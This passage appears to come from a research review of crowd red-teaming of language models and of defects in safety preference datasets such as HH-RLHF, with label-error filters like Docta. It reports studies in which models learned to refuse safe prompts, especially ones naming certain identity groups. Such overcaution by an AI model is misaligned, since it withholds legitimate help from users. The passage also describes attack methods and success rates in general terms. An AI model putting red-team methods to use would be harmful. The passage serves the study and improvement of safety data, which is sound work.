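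None of the three red-team samples looks much like the conversations that users flagged. Advice, software and images together account for 44% of the flagged sample, but only 0.6% of Anthropic's attacks, 0.7% of the contest's and 1.3% of STAR's. Some of the gap exists because STAR workers could not upload files, and users may flag replies that are useless rather than harmful. Even so, collecting many more attacks under any of these instructions would add few examples of the problems that users reported most.

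Within the assigned area, STAR covered most combinations of race and gender evenly. The exceptions were attacks on non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough people from those groups. Matching raters to targets can therefore leave gaps in coverage when a crowd includes too few people from a targeted group.

The even coverage also allowed a more detailed analysis of the assistant's failures. The assistant did not produce significantly more hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but the results differed between some combinations of the two. For example, it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Weidinger and colleagues say that the specific instructions gave them this detail at no extra cost, but comparing more combinations reliably takes more conversations, and the additional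 raters presumably cost money too.

#### Effects of matching and arbitration

To test the effect of matching, the researchers also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the conversations. For hate speech, raters from the group said the assistant had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both rules, raters from the group flagged 45%. The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, but 39% is much closer to their 41% rate for each rule.

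People in the targeted group objected more often than outsiders did to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more willing to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer. If most raters are outsiders, they can make the same errors, which majority voting then preserves. Neither group's ratings are automatically correct, although Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people affected should have more say.

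Matching attackers to the targeted group made less difference. Workers from that group carried out half of the attacks on it, and their success rate did not differ significantly from that of other workers. A developer with a limited recruitment budget may therefore gain more from matching raters than from matching attackers.

Agreement between STAR's raters was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no answers, on another measure corrected for chance. The yes-or-no figure is about the same as the 0.49 for Anthropic's attacks, even though STAR had more specific rules and matched raters. The two are only roughly comparable, because STAR's conversations were longer and covered different harms.

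Raters' written explanations show that some disagreements came from unclear rules, so clearer instructions could settle them. Weidinger and colleagues quote a rater who approved a story about two Asian girls overcoming prejudice because it argued against discrimination. Other raters thought any story built on harmful stereotypes broke the rule. Raters also disagreed about replies that repeated a stereotype and then warned against it.

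### Payment for accepted prompts

For *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from online workers who used assigned attack methods. An attack counted as successful if any of three models classified the prompt as harmful. Administrators then reviewed the prompt's quality, and workers received 2 yuan (about 28 US cents) for each prompt accepted. A final automatic check removed invalid prompts.

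Harmless prompts can easily pass the automatic test by accident. If each of the three models wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of those prompts will get at least one flag and pass. As Diao and colleagues describe it, the test also checks the prompt, not the assistant's reply, so an obviously harmful request could pass even if every assistant would refuse it. Administrators therefore have to do most of the quality control in their review.

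Paying only for accepted prompts removes the reward for unusable work, but workers aren't paid for the time they spend on rejected prompts. This payment rule discourages templates only if reviewers compare prompts with one another. Suppose a worker is paid 2 yuan per accepted prompt, takes five minutes to write an original one, and has half of them accepted. The worker earns 12 yuan an hour. Changing a few words in an accepted prompt might take 30 seconds, so if reviewers accepted every variation, the worker could earn 240 yuan an hour.

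Diao and colleagues do not say what share of prompts the reviewers rejected. They compare how similar the items within each dataset are, using a score based on a language model's representation of each text. The average was 0.41 for the SEAS training data and 0.61 for Anthropic's attacks, so the SEAS prompts were less alike.

This is weak evidence for the payment rule. The researchers rewrote prompts by hand and added material from existing datasets, either of which could have increased variety. They also describe the score in two incompatible ways, once as an average over each item's closest match and once as an average over all pairs. If they used the closest match, Anthropic's dataset was at a disadvantage because it is more than twice as large, so each item has more chances of a close match.

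Prompts with low similarity to one another can also cover attack methods and topics unevenly. Of about 18,000 SEAS prompts, roughly 4,200 use role play, while only 351 are plain requests with no special method of attack, and only 32 of those concern health.

Diao and colleagues gave the collected prompts to a model as examples for writing more attacks. This produces more attacks from each crowd-written prompt, but it can also carry the prompts' defects into the new attacks. They acknowledge that the initial dataset may limit the variety and quality of the model's output.

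### Contests

A contest rewards the best entries instead of paying for each one. The DEF CON event covered eight models from different developers over three days in August 2023. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 2,000 volunteers took part, including security professionals, novices and children. Anthropic recruited about a sixth as many people in eight months.

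The larger crowd still concentrated on a few subjects. In Weidinger and colleagues' sample, four of the 20 themes account for 52% of the contest conversations: AI training and refusals, personal and financial data, passwords, and mathematics. Of the 437 mathematics conversations across all four sources, 359 come from the contest.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for easily recognised harms can strengthen this tendency. Scoring could explain the contest's focus on passwords and personal data, since an organiser can check for these more easily than for a subtle stereotype. Conversations on the same theme can differ, so the counts do not measure how many entries were near-duplicates. They also do not measure what share of the entries was usable. This share is especially unclear for the refusals theme, which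 could contain both failed attacks and unusual questions about how the models were trained.

### How practitioners judge quality

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red-team datasets. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through a huge number of possible prompts, and they judged a dataset mainly by its attack success rate, coverage and diversity. The other two treated red-teaming as a classification task, with labels for harmful content and scores such as F1.

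Four interviewees warned that coverage without diversity leads to redundancy, because many prompts may differ by only a few words. The researchers looked for people to interview through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and stopped after the first 100 search results because many of the later ones duplicated better-known datasets. A developer who combines several public datasets may therefore collect the same attacks more than once.

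Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that in the search approach, efficiency mattered more than labels fixed in advance. This makes errors in judging success especially important. If an automatic judge wrongly counts a harmless reply as harmful, the attack success rate goes up and the dataset looks better. A dataset of successful attacks can then collect the judge's mistakes, just as Adversarial NLI collected workers' mistakes by selecting model failures.

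The success rate also depends on the model and can fall quickly as models improve. Diao and colleagues tested several assistants on Anthropic's attacks, using a classifier to judge the replies. GPT-4 gave a harmful reply to 0.45% of the attacks and Mistral 7B to 5.35%, compared with 15.5% and 48.4% of the SEAS test prompts. These low rates on Anthropic's attacks make the dataset a weak test now of whether an assistant can withstand new attacks. The attacks may still have been effective when the workers wrote them, because newer assistants may have trained on Anthropic's public data and the original workers could adapt their messages during a conversation.

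Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets, and 19 worked with single prompts instead of longer conversations. Single prompts take less work to write and check, but they don't reveal harms that develop over several turns or depend on what someone said earlier. The interviews may not reflect practice at the largest AI companies, since 15 of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry.

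Companies also buy red-teaming from outside firms, often overseas. Gillespie and colleagues point out, in discussing labour protections, that work is harder to trace when it is passed to a scattered temporary workforce. Outsourcing can also make quality harder to check. A developer who receives only the finished conversations, without worker numbers or pay details, cannot tell whether 300 people wrote them or 50, or whether the payment rule rewarded workers for reusing templates.

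## Defects in preference pairs about harm

In Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons, the "chosen" reply is the one the worker found less harmful, whether or not it was acceptable. Anthropic published these comparisons in 2022, along with its helpfulness comparisons, as HH-RLHF ("Helpful and Harmless" data for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Many developers have trained on the dataset, and several research teams have searched it for defects.

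### How a pair sets the scores

The formula given earlier, P = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), converts a score gap Δ into the chance P that a worker prefers the chosen reply. It is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average of −log P over all pairs. Suppose the model already scores one reply 2 points above another. Then −log P is 0.13 if the label agrees with this order and 2.13 if it contradicts it. Training moves the two scores in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A wrong label on a pair this clear-cut therefore moves the scores about seven times as much as a right one.

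Random labeling errors shrink the gap between the scores a model learns for the two responses in a pair, but they do not reverse the order unless more than half the labels are wrong. If workers mislabel a random 10% of the pairs of some kind, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, and at 25% it is about 1.1.

The predictions depend only on the difference between two replies' scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them, and no score marks where "acceptable" begins. In an invented variation on the quiz example, one reply suggests photographing the brother-in-law's cards and the other suggests breaking into his car to steal them. The worker correctly marks the break-in as more harmful, and training raises the score of the photographing reply relative to it, although both replies help the user cheat. Other pairs may correct this. If another pair marks photographing the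 cards as more harmful than a refusal, the model can learn to rank the refusal first and the break-in last. But if few pairs contain an acceptable reply, the model has little evidence about how to rank such replies.

Some developers don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same formula to the language model itself, scoring a reply by how much more probable it has become since training began. Developers often train the model to imitate the chosen replies before DPO. This stage doesn't use the rejected replies, so if a chosen reply is harmful, the model is trained to imitate it.

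### What the chosen replies contain

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF. They counted more than 200 models already trained on the dataset. About 73% of it concerns helpfulness. The rest comes from red-teaming and includes some 42,000 chosen conversations. The researchers read 400 of these to draw up categories, then sorted a random sample of 4,200 into those categories themselves.

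In only 11.8% of the sampled conversations did the assistant respond acceptably, by declining for safety reasons or explaining why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the assistant failed, producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. In the remaining 43.7%, the assistant answered the attack or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups, and the researchers concluded that the reply was preferred only because the alternative was worse.

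With 4,200 conversations, chance variation in these percentages is at most about 1.5 points either way. The classifications are less certain, because only one person sorted each conversation. The categories also have no obvious place for an ordinary helpful answer, which was the right response to some prompts. For example, workers asked whether time flows only forward and what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. If the researchers counted straightforward answers to such questions as failures to refuse, the harmful share is somewhat too high.

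These irrelevant prompts formed one of ten groups when the researchers sorted the attacks by topic, alongside groups such as theft, racist language, drugs and harmful pranks. HH-RLHF has no severity labels, so a pair about alphabet soup has the same weight in training as one about a violent crime.

The two parts of the dataset also differ in how often they mention certain groups. Chehbouni and colleagues counted 50 identity terms in the prompts and found that "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming part. Even if every label were correct, a model could learn from this imbalance to treat a group's name as a sign of danger.

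### Refusals learned from the pairs

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three models on three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus the pairs whose prompts contained an identity term. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen replies, then applied DPO. They tested each model on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts in which some of the safe ones sound dangerous, generating 25 replies to each prompt. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

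Models trained only on the helpful part refused at most 1.4% of the time, even for unsafe prompts. The table gives the refusal rates for the other two versions.

| Model | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, no identity terms | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, no identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
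| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The models clearly learned from the red-teaming pairs to refuse, and to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. Some of these refusals were probably failures to understand the prompt, similar to the 44.5% of chosen replies that were merely unhelpful. After training on the full data, GPT-2 large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its replies, and the researchers noticed replies that apologized for not understanding the question. The phrase-matching program could count such replies as safe refusals.

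For a second test, the researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into each of XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 large, trained on the full data, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Removing the pairs with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group.

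This supports the idea that the models had linked certain groups with harm, but the removal also made them refuse less in general. On XSTest, all three models refused fewer unsafe prompts, and the gap between refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts widened only for OPT, by about one point. The researchers did not test removing the same number of pairs at random, which would have shown how much of the change came from having less data. They warn that the filtered version is not meant as an improvement.

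Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately chose small, old models, because a model without earlier safety training can have learned its refusals only from HH-RLHF. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from these pairs, but a current model that also trains on better data might learn much less from them. The researchers also criticize how others explain such refusals. Half of the 100 papers they surveyed treated a loss of helpfulness as a necessary trade-off for safety, when oversimplified goals or poor data could also be the cause.

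### Keeping only safe replies paired with unsafe ones

A developer can remove the ambiguity of "less harmful" by requiring the chosen reply to be safe and the rejected one unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applied this rule to part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge every reply under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. Of 92,840 pairs, 10,931 met the requirement.

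The published percentages are enough to work out roughly what was wrong with the others.

| GPT-4o-mini's judgement | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The judge would have reversed the labels only for the pairs in the last row, which number roughly 1,000, or about 1% of the total. Kumar and colleagues call the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF effectively inverted, which is too strong because in most of the discarded pairs both replies were unsafe, and the judge did not examine whether the chosen one was safer.

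PKU-SafeRLHF allows for this with a separate safe-or-unsafe flag for each reply, so a developer can select safe replies without a new judge (*Suan*, 2026). Not all recent work uses these flags. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for example, builds its pairs from the label for the safer reply.

Other counts for PKU-SafeRLHF are much lower than 82%. *Negating Negatives* (2024) reports that both replies are unsafe in 47.1% of pairs and that 33.9% of preferred replies are toxic. These two figures must come from different tests, because if both replies are unsafe in 47.1% of pairs, at least 47.1% of preferred replies are unsafe. The dataset also has several versions of very different sizes, and differences in their mix of pairs may explain some of the gap from 82%.

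#### Why 6.6% and 43.7% can both be right

In the HH-RLHF pairs, GPT-4o-mini labeled 6.6% of the chosen replies unsafe, whereas the audit found 43.7% harmful. The two studies looked at different parts of the dataset. The audit covered only red-teaming conversations, while Kumar and colleagues used what they call the single-turn subset, pairs with one user message before the reply. This subset has 49,388 pairs, more than the whole red-teaming part, so it must include helpfulness pairs. Both replies to a question about cooking or history are nearly always safe, which explains why 85% of the subset's pairs have two safe replies.

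If 43.7% of the red-teaming pairs and none of the helpfulness pairs had a harmful chosen reply, about 12% of the subset's chosen replies would be harmful, assuming it contained the two kinds in the same proportions as the full dataset. The mix of the two kinds therefore accounts for most of the difference. Single-turn pairs also leave out the later stages of an attack, when the worker has had time to steer the assistant.

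The judge's standard probably accounts for some of the rest. Its policy does not mention theft or invasion of privacy, both common aims of the attacks. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies to harmful prompts, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed a reply that people considered unsafe. That error rate may not apply to a dataset full of harmless questions, but the tendency to pass unsafe replies suggests that 6.6% is too low.

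The filter also discarded much usable material, including comparisons between two safe replies, which can teach a model to be helpful, and between two unsafe ones, which can teach it which harm is worse. The remaining data was uneven, since only 2.1% of the prompts concerned malware or cyberattacks and about 11% were not clearly harmful. Kumar and colleagues trained every model in their main experiments on the cleaned pairs, so those experiments do not show whether the cleaning helped.

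### Relabelling with GPT-4

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, kept far more of HH-RLHF. To make a cleaned version called CHH-RLHF, they had GPT-4 choose the better reply in each pair four times. They kept a pair if at least three of the four choices matched, even if the worker had chosen the other reply. They removed pairs that GPT-4 labeled toxic, pairs on which its choices split two to two, and pairs with identical or empty replies. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts.

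| Set | Pairs | GPT-4 preferred the rejected reply | Toxic | Split two to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 76,256 | 27.5% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Red-teaming test set | 2,307 | 21.0% | 39.1% | 5.0% |
| Helpful test set, "base" | 2,341 | 23.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Helpful test set, "rejection" | 2,746 | 30.1% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Helpful test set, "online" | 1,134 | 42.2% | 0.5% | 5.3% |

The training set is less than half the size of the public one, and its share of toxic pairs is as low as in the helpful test sets. It therefore probably contains few red-teaming pairs, so its 27.5% figure is little evidence about judgements of harm.

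The red-teaming test set provides the best independent check on the audit. GPT-4 was told to refuse to choose if both replies were toxic or harmful, and it did so in 39.1% of pairs. If workers usually picked the less harmful reply, this figure should be close to the share of pairs in which the chosen reply was harmful, which the audit put at 43.7%. The two teams therefore got similar results using different methods on the same kind of data.

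The disagreements between GPT-4 and the workers are harder to interpret. GPT-4 was instructed to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the red-teaming workers had judged only harm. Suppose one reply answers a mildly rude question fully and the other changes the subject. A worker could correctly mark the full answer as more harmful, and GPT-4 could correctly prefer it. The published prompt also lists the original chosen reply first, so if GPT-4 tended to favour the first reply, it would have agreed with the workers too often.

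Liu, Yi and colleagues then tested ten publicly available reward models on the cleaned sets. On the red-teaming set, the models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 77% (random guessing would score 50%). They conclude that several of the models are unreliable proxies for human preferences. However, the scores measure agreement with GPT-4, so a model that had accurately learned the workers' stricter standard would score lower.

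### Why the error estimates differ

Several other papers quantify errors in HH-RLHF. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, judge whether the label was wrong in a random sample of test pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked whether the chosen answers were factually correct.

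| Source | Data | Detector | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 49,388 single-turn pairs | GPT-4o-mini | The chosen reply is unsafe | 6.6% |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | Random test pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model finds the label at fault | 18.4% |
| Liu, Yi and colleagues | 76,256 training pairs, mostly about helpfulness | GPT-4, asked four times | GPT-4 prefers the rejected reply | 27.5% |
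| Pan and colleagues | 321,600 items, apparently single replies | Cleanlab | The label looks unlikely for that item | 39.0% |
| *Wait, that's not an option* | 50 examples from a filtered set | Three annotators | The chosen answer is factually wrong | Over 40% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 4,200 red-teaming conversations | The researchers | The chosen reply is harmful | 43.7% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things. The first row, the last row and the row on factual errors concern the quality of a reply. The other three concern the label, and each uses a different reference point. A chosen reply can be harmful and factually wrong but still correctly labelled, if the other reply was worse.

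#### The 18% estimate

The figure of 18.4% depends on Gemini's judgement. When *First-Order In-Context Shapley* added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, including some in pairs that the paper's method had flagged as suspicious. The count fell to 118 when at least two models had to confirm an error, and to 38 when all three did. The models differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling a label wrong, so the estimate can vary severalfold with the choice of judge.

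#### Contradictions without mistakes

A reward model can also help find mislabeled pairs. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label preference pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and looked for pairs where the reward model's scores conflicted with the labels. They took the human labels in HH-RLHF as the standard, so they were looking for the language model's mistakes, not the workers'. They point out that a trained reward model's scores can contradict a pair's label either because the pair lacks any strong feature for the model to use or because the label conflicts with what the model has learned from other pairs. Only the second reason suggests a labeling mistake, and even then the reward model could be wrong.

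Even a perfect reward model would contradict some labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 1 between two replies means that about 27% of workers prefer the lower-scoring one. If those preferences are sincere, these workers' labels will contradict the scores even when nobody misclicks.

Agreement between people gives a rough idea of how common this is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 72.6% agreement among screened labellers on a different dataset. If all pairs were equally hard, that rate would mean each person gave the less common answer about 16% of the time. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers would mean about 25%. Ordinary disagreement could therefore account for many contradicted labels, including some of the 27.5% that GPT-4 would have reversed.

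#### The 39% estimate

Pan and colleagues' estimate is probably the least suitable as an error rate for pairs. They flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items. HH-RLHF has half that number of training pairs, and their method scores one reply at a time, so Cleanlab apparently had to classify each reply as chosen or rejected without the other reply in the pair, even though the label depends partly on that other reply.

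Such a test would flag some labels as wrong even if every label were correct. Suppose each pair contains two random replies and workers always choose the better one. A reply that is better than 60% of all replies wins 60% of its comparisons, so someone who sees only that reply should guess "chosen" and will be wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all replies, the best possible guess is wrong 25% of the time. This calculation shows that many of the 39% could be false alarms, but not how many, because Cleanlab's rule is more elaborate.

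Experiments with another detector support the same conclusion. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that the detector was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate at classifying a single reply as chosen or rejected than at picking the preferred reply from a pair.

The rest of Pan and colleagues' noise table fits this explanation. The flagged share was 47.8% for SHP, another dataset of human comparisons, but only 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. For the last three, the researchers used ratings of individual replies, such as how severe the harm was, which a classifier can check without seeing a second reply. The 1.4% therefore does not mean that workers compared replies far more accurately in PKU-SafeRLHF than in HH-RLHF. It is also compatible with Kumar and colleagues discarding 84% of their PKU-SafeRLHF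 pairs, since a reply can be accurately labelled as harmful.

In GPT-4's red-teaming set, 39.1% of pairs had two toxic replies. This is close to Cleanlab's 39.0% only by chance, since Cleanlab's figure is the share of labels that looked doubtful.

### Mistakes, near-ties, disagreements and "safer" labels

A contradicted label may be a mistake that the worker would correct after a second look, such as a misclick or a judgement made without reading to the end. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranks pairs by how much higher reward models score the chosen reply than the rejected one, on average, and treats most labels in the lowest 10% as wrong. In the bottom 30% to 40%, it finds very little difference between the chosen and rejected replies. These proportions depend on the reward models, so a mistake that many workers shared could rank near the top.

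Near-ties, pairs in which the two replies are about equally good, seem to be common in HH-RLHF. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds that its paired replies are often much more alike than those in other datasets. It also finds that when labels are flipped at random, a reward model's predictions for HH-RLHF fall towards 50% sooner than for most of the other datasets, which may mean that the original labels were already noisier. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, the detector's errors on HH-RLHF were concentrated in pairs of similar length, where the researchers considered the preference most subjective.

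A near-tie needs no correction. If half the workers prefer each reply, the Bradley–Terry formula correctly gives the two replies equal scores. Such pairs waste money and inflate any estimate that counts contradicted labels, but they do less damage than a confident mistake. A filter that flips their labels only replaces one arbitrary label with another.

In a value disagreement, each annotator answers consistently but they apply different standards, whereas in inconsistency one annotator gives conflicting answers to similar pairs. One worker may reject any joke about religion, while another objects only to insults. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses. A safety model trained to refuse all critical medical questions may flag that advice as unsafe. A written policy may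 help annotators agree. When three annotators applied a published policy to replies from nine kinds of attack, they reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for success ratings in Anthropic's data, where "harmful" had no definition. The material was different, so the policy may explain only part of the gap. Without a policy, extra votes would only show which standard was more common in the crowd.

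A label that marks one reply as safer than the other can be accurate and still mislead a developer who reads it as "safe". This seems to be the largest problem in the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, where the audit and GPT-4 both found harmful replies in about four pairs out of ten. Workers who judge overall quality can also prefer a reply because it is clear and confident, even if it is less accurate or less safe, as *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) points out for medical advice. Neither problem shows up as disagreement between workers, who may all prefer the same confident reply.

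Adding a third option, "both are harmful", would prevent some of this with little extra work. Workers could use it to mark pairs in which the winner should never serve as an example. A developer could then use those pairs to train a reward model but leave them out of the stage in which the language model imitates chosen replies.

NVIDIA avoided relative labels for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Five open models wrote replies to each prompt, and filters sorted them. For a harmful prompt, the pair consists of a safe reply and an unsafe one. For a safe prompt, the rejected reply is an unnecessary refusal, which teaches the model not to decline harmless questions. This addresses two faults that the audit found in HH-RLHF, harmful chosen replies and unhelpful chosen replies that teach models to refuse. However, "safe" now means whatever passes the filters, and any harm they miss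 can enter the data as a chosen reply.

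## Filters that look for wrong labels

Paying people to reread every item costs about as much as the original labelling. Automatic filters can reduce this cost by flagging the labels most likely to be wrong. The developer can then send the flagged items to people for rereading, delete them, or replace their labels without further checks. A filter's precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall is the share of all wrong labels that it flags.

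### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, present Docta, a filter that needs only the texts and their labels. A pretrained model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Docta then finds each text's nearest neighbours. The method relies on the assumption, called clusterability, that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label. If this holds and two neighbours have different labels, one of the labels is wrong.

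Docta uses these disagreements to estimate a transition matrix T, which gives the probability that an item of each true class receives each label. For a perfectly labelled dataset, T would be the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues define a dataset's credibility by how close T comes to this:

credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K),

where K is the number of classes and ‖T − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of T − I. Credibility is 1 for perfect labels and 0 if every label is wrong.

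In an invented example, a dataset has 500 safe and 500 harmful items, and workers mislabel 10% of the safe ones and 20% of the harmful ones.

| | Labelled "safe" | Labelled "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 450 | 50 |
| Truly harmful | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 450 |

The norm is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.32. With two classes, √(2K) is 2, so credibility is about 0.84.

The developer sees only the totals in the bottom row. To estimate the rest, Docta counts how often neighbours have the same label. Two neighbours are both labelled "safe" 81% of the time if they are truly safe and 4% of the time if they are truly harmful, or 42.5% of the time overall. Three neighbours are all labelled "safe" 36.9% of the time overall. These two percentages and the 55% of single items labelled "safe" give three equations for three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of truly safe items.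 Swapping the two true classes would fit the counts equally well, so the developer also has to assume that most labels are right.

Docta then scores each label by its cosine similarity to the neighbours' labels. If eight of an item's ten neighbours are labelled "harmful" and two "safe", the label "safe" scores 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.24 and the label "harmful" scores 0.97. The transition matrix determines how many low-scoring labels to flag. In the 1,000-label example, 100 of the 550 "safe" labels and 50 of the 450 "harmful" labels are wrong, so Docta flags the 100 lowest-scoring "safe" labels and the 50 lowest-scoring "harmful" labels. These counts match the number of errors, but some of the flagged labels may be correct, because a correctly labelled item whose neighbours belong to the other class can score lower than a mislabelled one.

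### Docta's results for safety data

Zhu and colleagues applied Docta to 11 sets of labels and flagged 6.16% of them on average. The table gives four of the results. Safe RLHF is the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset discussed earlier, BeaverTails is another Peking University dataset with safe-or-unsafe labels, and Civil Comments contains about two million comments from internet users.

| Dataset | Estimated error rates for the two classes | Credibility | Labels flagged |
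|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 12.5% and 10.7% | 0.88 | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | 15.4% and 11.1% | 0.87 | 6.96% |
| Anthropic's red-team attacks | 17.4% and 18.7% | 0.82 | 12.36% |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 29.7% and 22.7% | 0.74 | 4.82% |

Under the cut-off rule, the share of labels flagged should lie between the two estimated error rates. In every row it is below both, and for Civil Comments it is less than a quarter of the lower rate. Zhu and colleagues describe the filter as conservative because the estimated credibility remains below 1 after cleaning. Either the filter leaves many errors in place or the matrix overestimates how many there are.

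The red-team figure of 12.36% also includes mistakes that the researchers introduced when they converted the data, so it is not the error rate of Anthropic's workers. The researchers counted the two lowest ratings of an attack's success as harmless and the other three as harmful. They also added single exchanges cut from longer conversations and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. In one flagged "harmful" item, the user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. That label is wrong for the exchange but may have been right for the conversation it apparently came from.

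#### Human checks of the flagged labels

For Civil Comments, Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators re-read 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones. The annotators found 415 wrong labels among the flagged comments, a precision of 41.5%, and 189 among the unflagged ones. The researchers report a hit rate of 68.71%, which is the share of the 604 wrong labels that were among the flagged comments.

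That figure greatly overstates recall, because half of the sample was flagged but only 4.82% of the full dataset was. Flagged errors make up about 0.0482 × 0.415 = 2% of all labels in the dataset, and unflagged errors about 0.9518 × 0.189 = 18%. By the annotators' standard, Docta therefore found only about a tenth of the errors.

Flipping the flagged labels automatically would have made this dataset worse, because it would have changed 585 correct labels for every 415 wrong ones. The annotators agreed with 73 of the 97 changes from toxic to non-toxic (75%), but with only 342 of the 903 changes from non-toxic to toxic (38%).

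Zhu and colleagues estimate that Docta could save about 90% of the human work needed to find missed toxic comments. The estimate assumes that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled non-toxic. If errors are as common as the annotators found, a flagged comment is only about 2.2 times as likely as an unflagged one to have a wrong label, whether that label is toxic or non-toxic.

A smaller check gave much better results. The researchers drew 200 random items each from Civil Comments, BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, and found that cleaning raised label accuracy from 89–92% to 95–97%. Cleaning changed 4.82% of the labels in Civil Comments, so about 94% of those changes would have to be right to produce the 4.25-point gain reported there, compared with 41.5% in the larger check. The larger check is stronger evidence for Civil Comments, because a random sample of 200 comments contains only about ten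 changed labels and the annotators in the smaller check saw explanations from ChatGPT before deciding. But the larger check may not apply to BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, where the smaller check is the only one reported. Zhu and colleagues report no such check for the red-team attacks.

### Similar prompts with opposite replies

Safety data often contains pairs of nearly identical conversations in which the assistant helps in one and refuses in the other. These pairs violate the assumption that neighbours have the same true label.

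Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons are an extreme case. Zhu and colleagues split each pair into two items, labelling the preferred conversation harmless and the other harmful. Most pairs differ only in the final reply, so the two items are likely to be each other's nearest neighbours even though their labels are always opposite. Docta estimated an error rate of about 50% for both classes, the rate random labels would produce, and flagged 15.11% of the labels.

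Zhu and colleagues blame splitting the pairs, because if both conversations in a pair are harmful, one is still labelled "harmless". The twins would have a similar effect even if every label were right. Under Docta's assumption, neighbours' labels must agree at least half the time, however many random errors workers make. If the closest neighbour of most items is a twin with the opposite label, agreement falls below half. No transition matrix fits this pattern, and the closest fit is one with random labels. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations, and both probably contributed.

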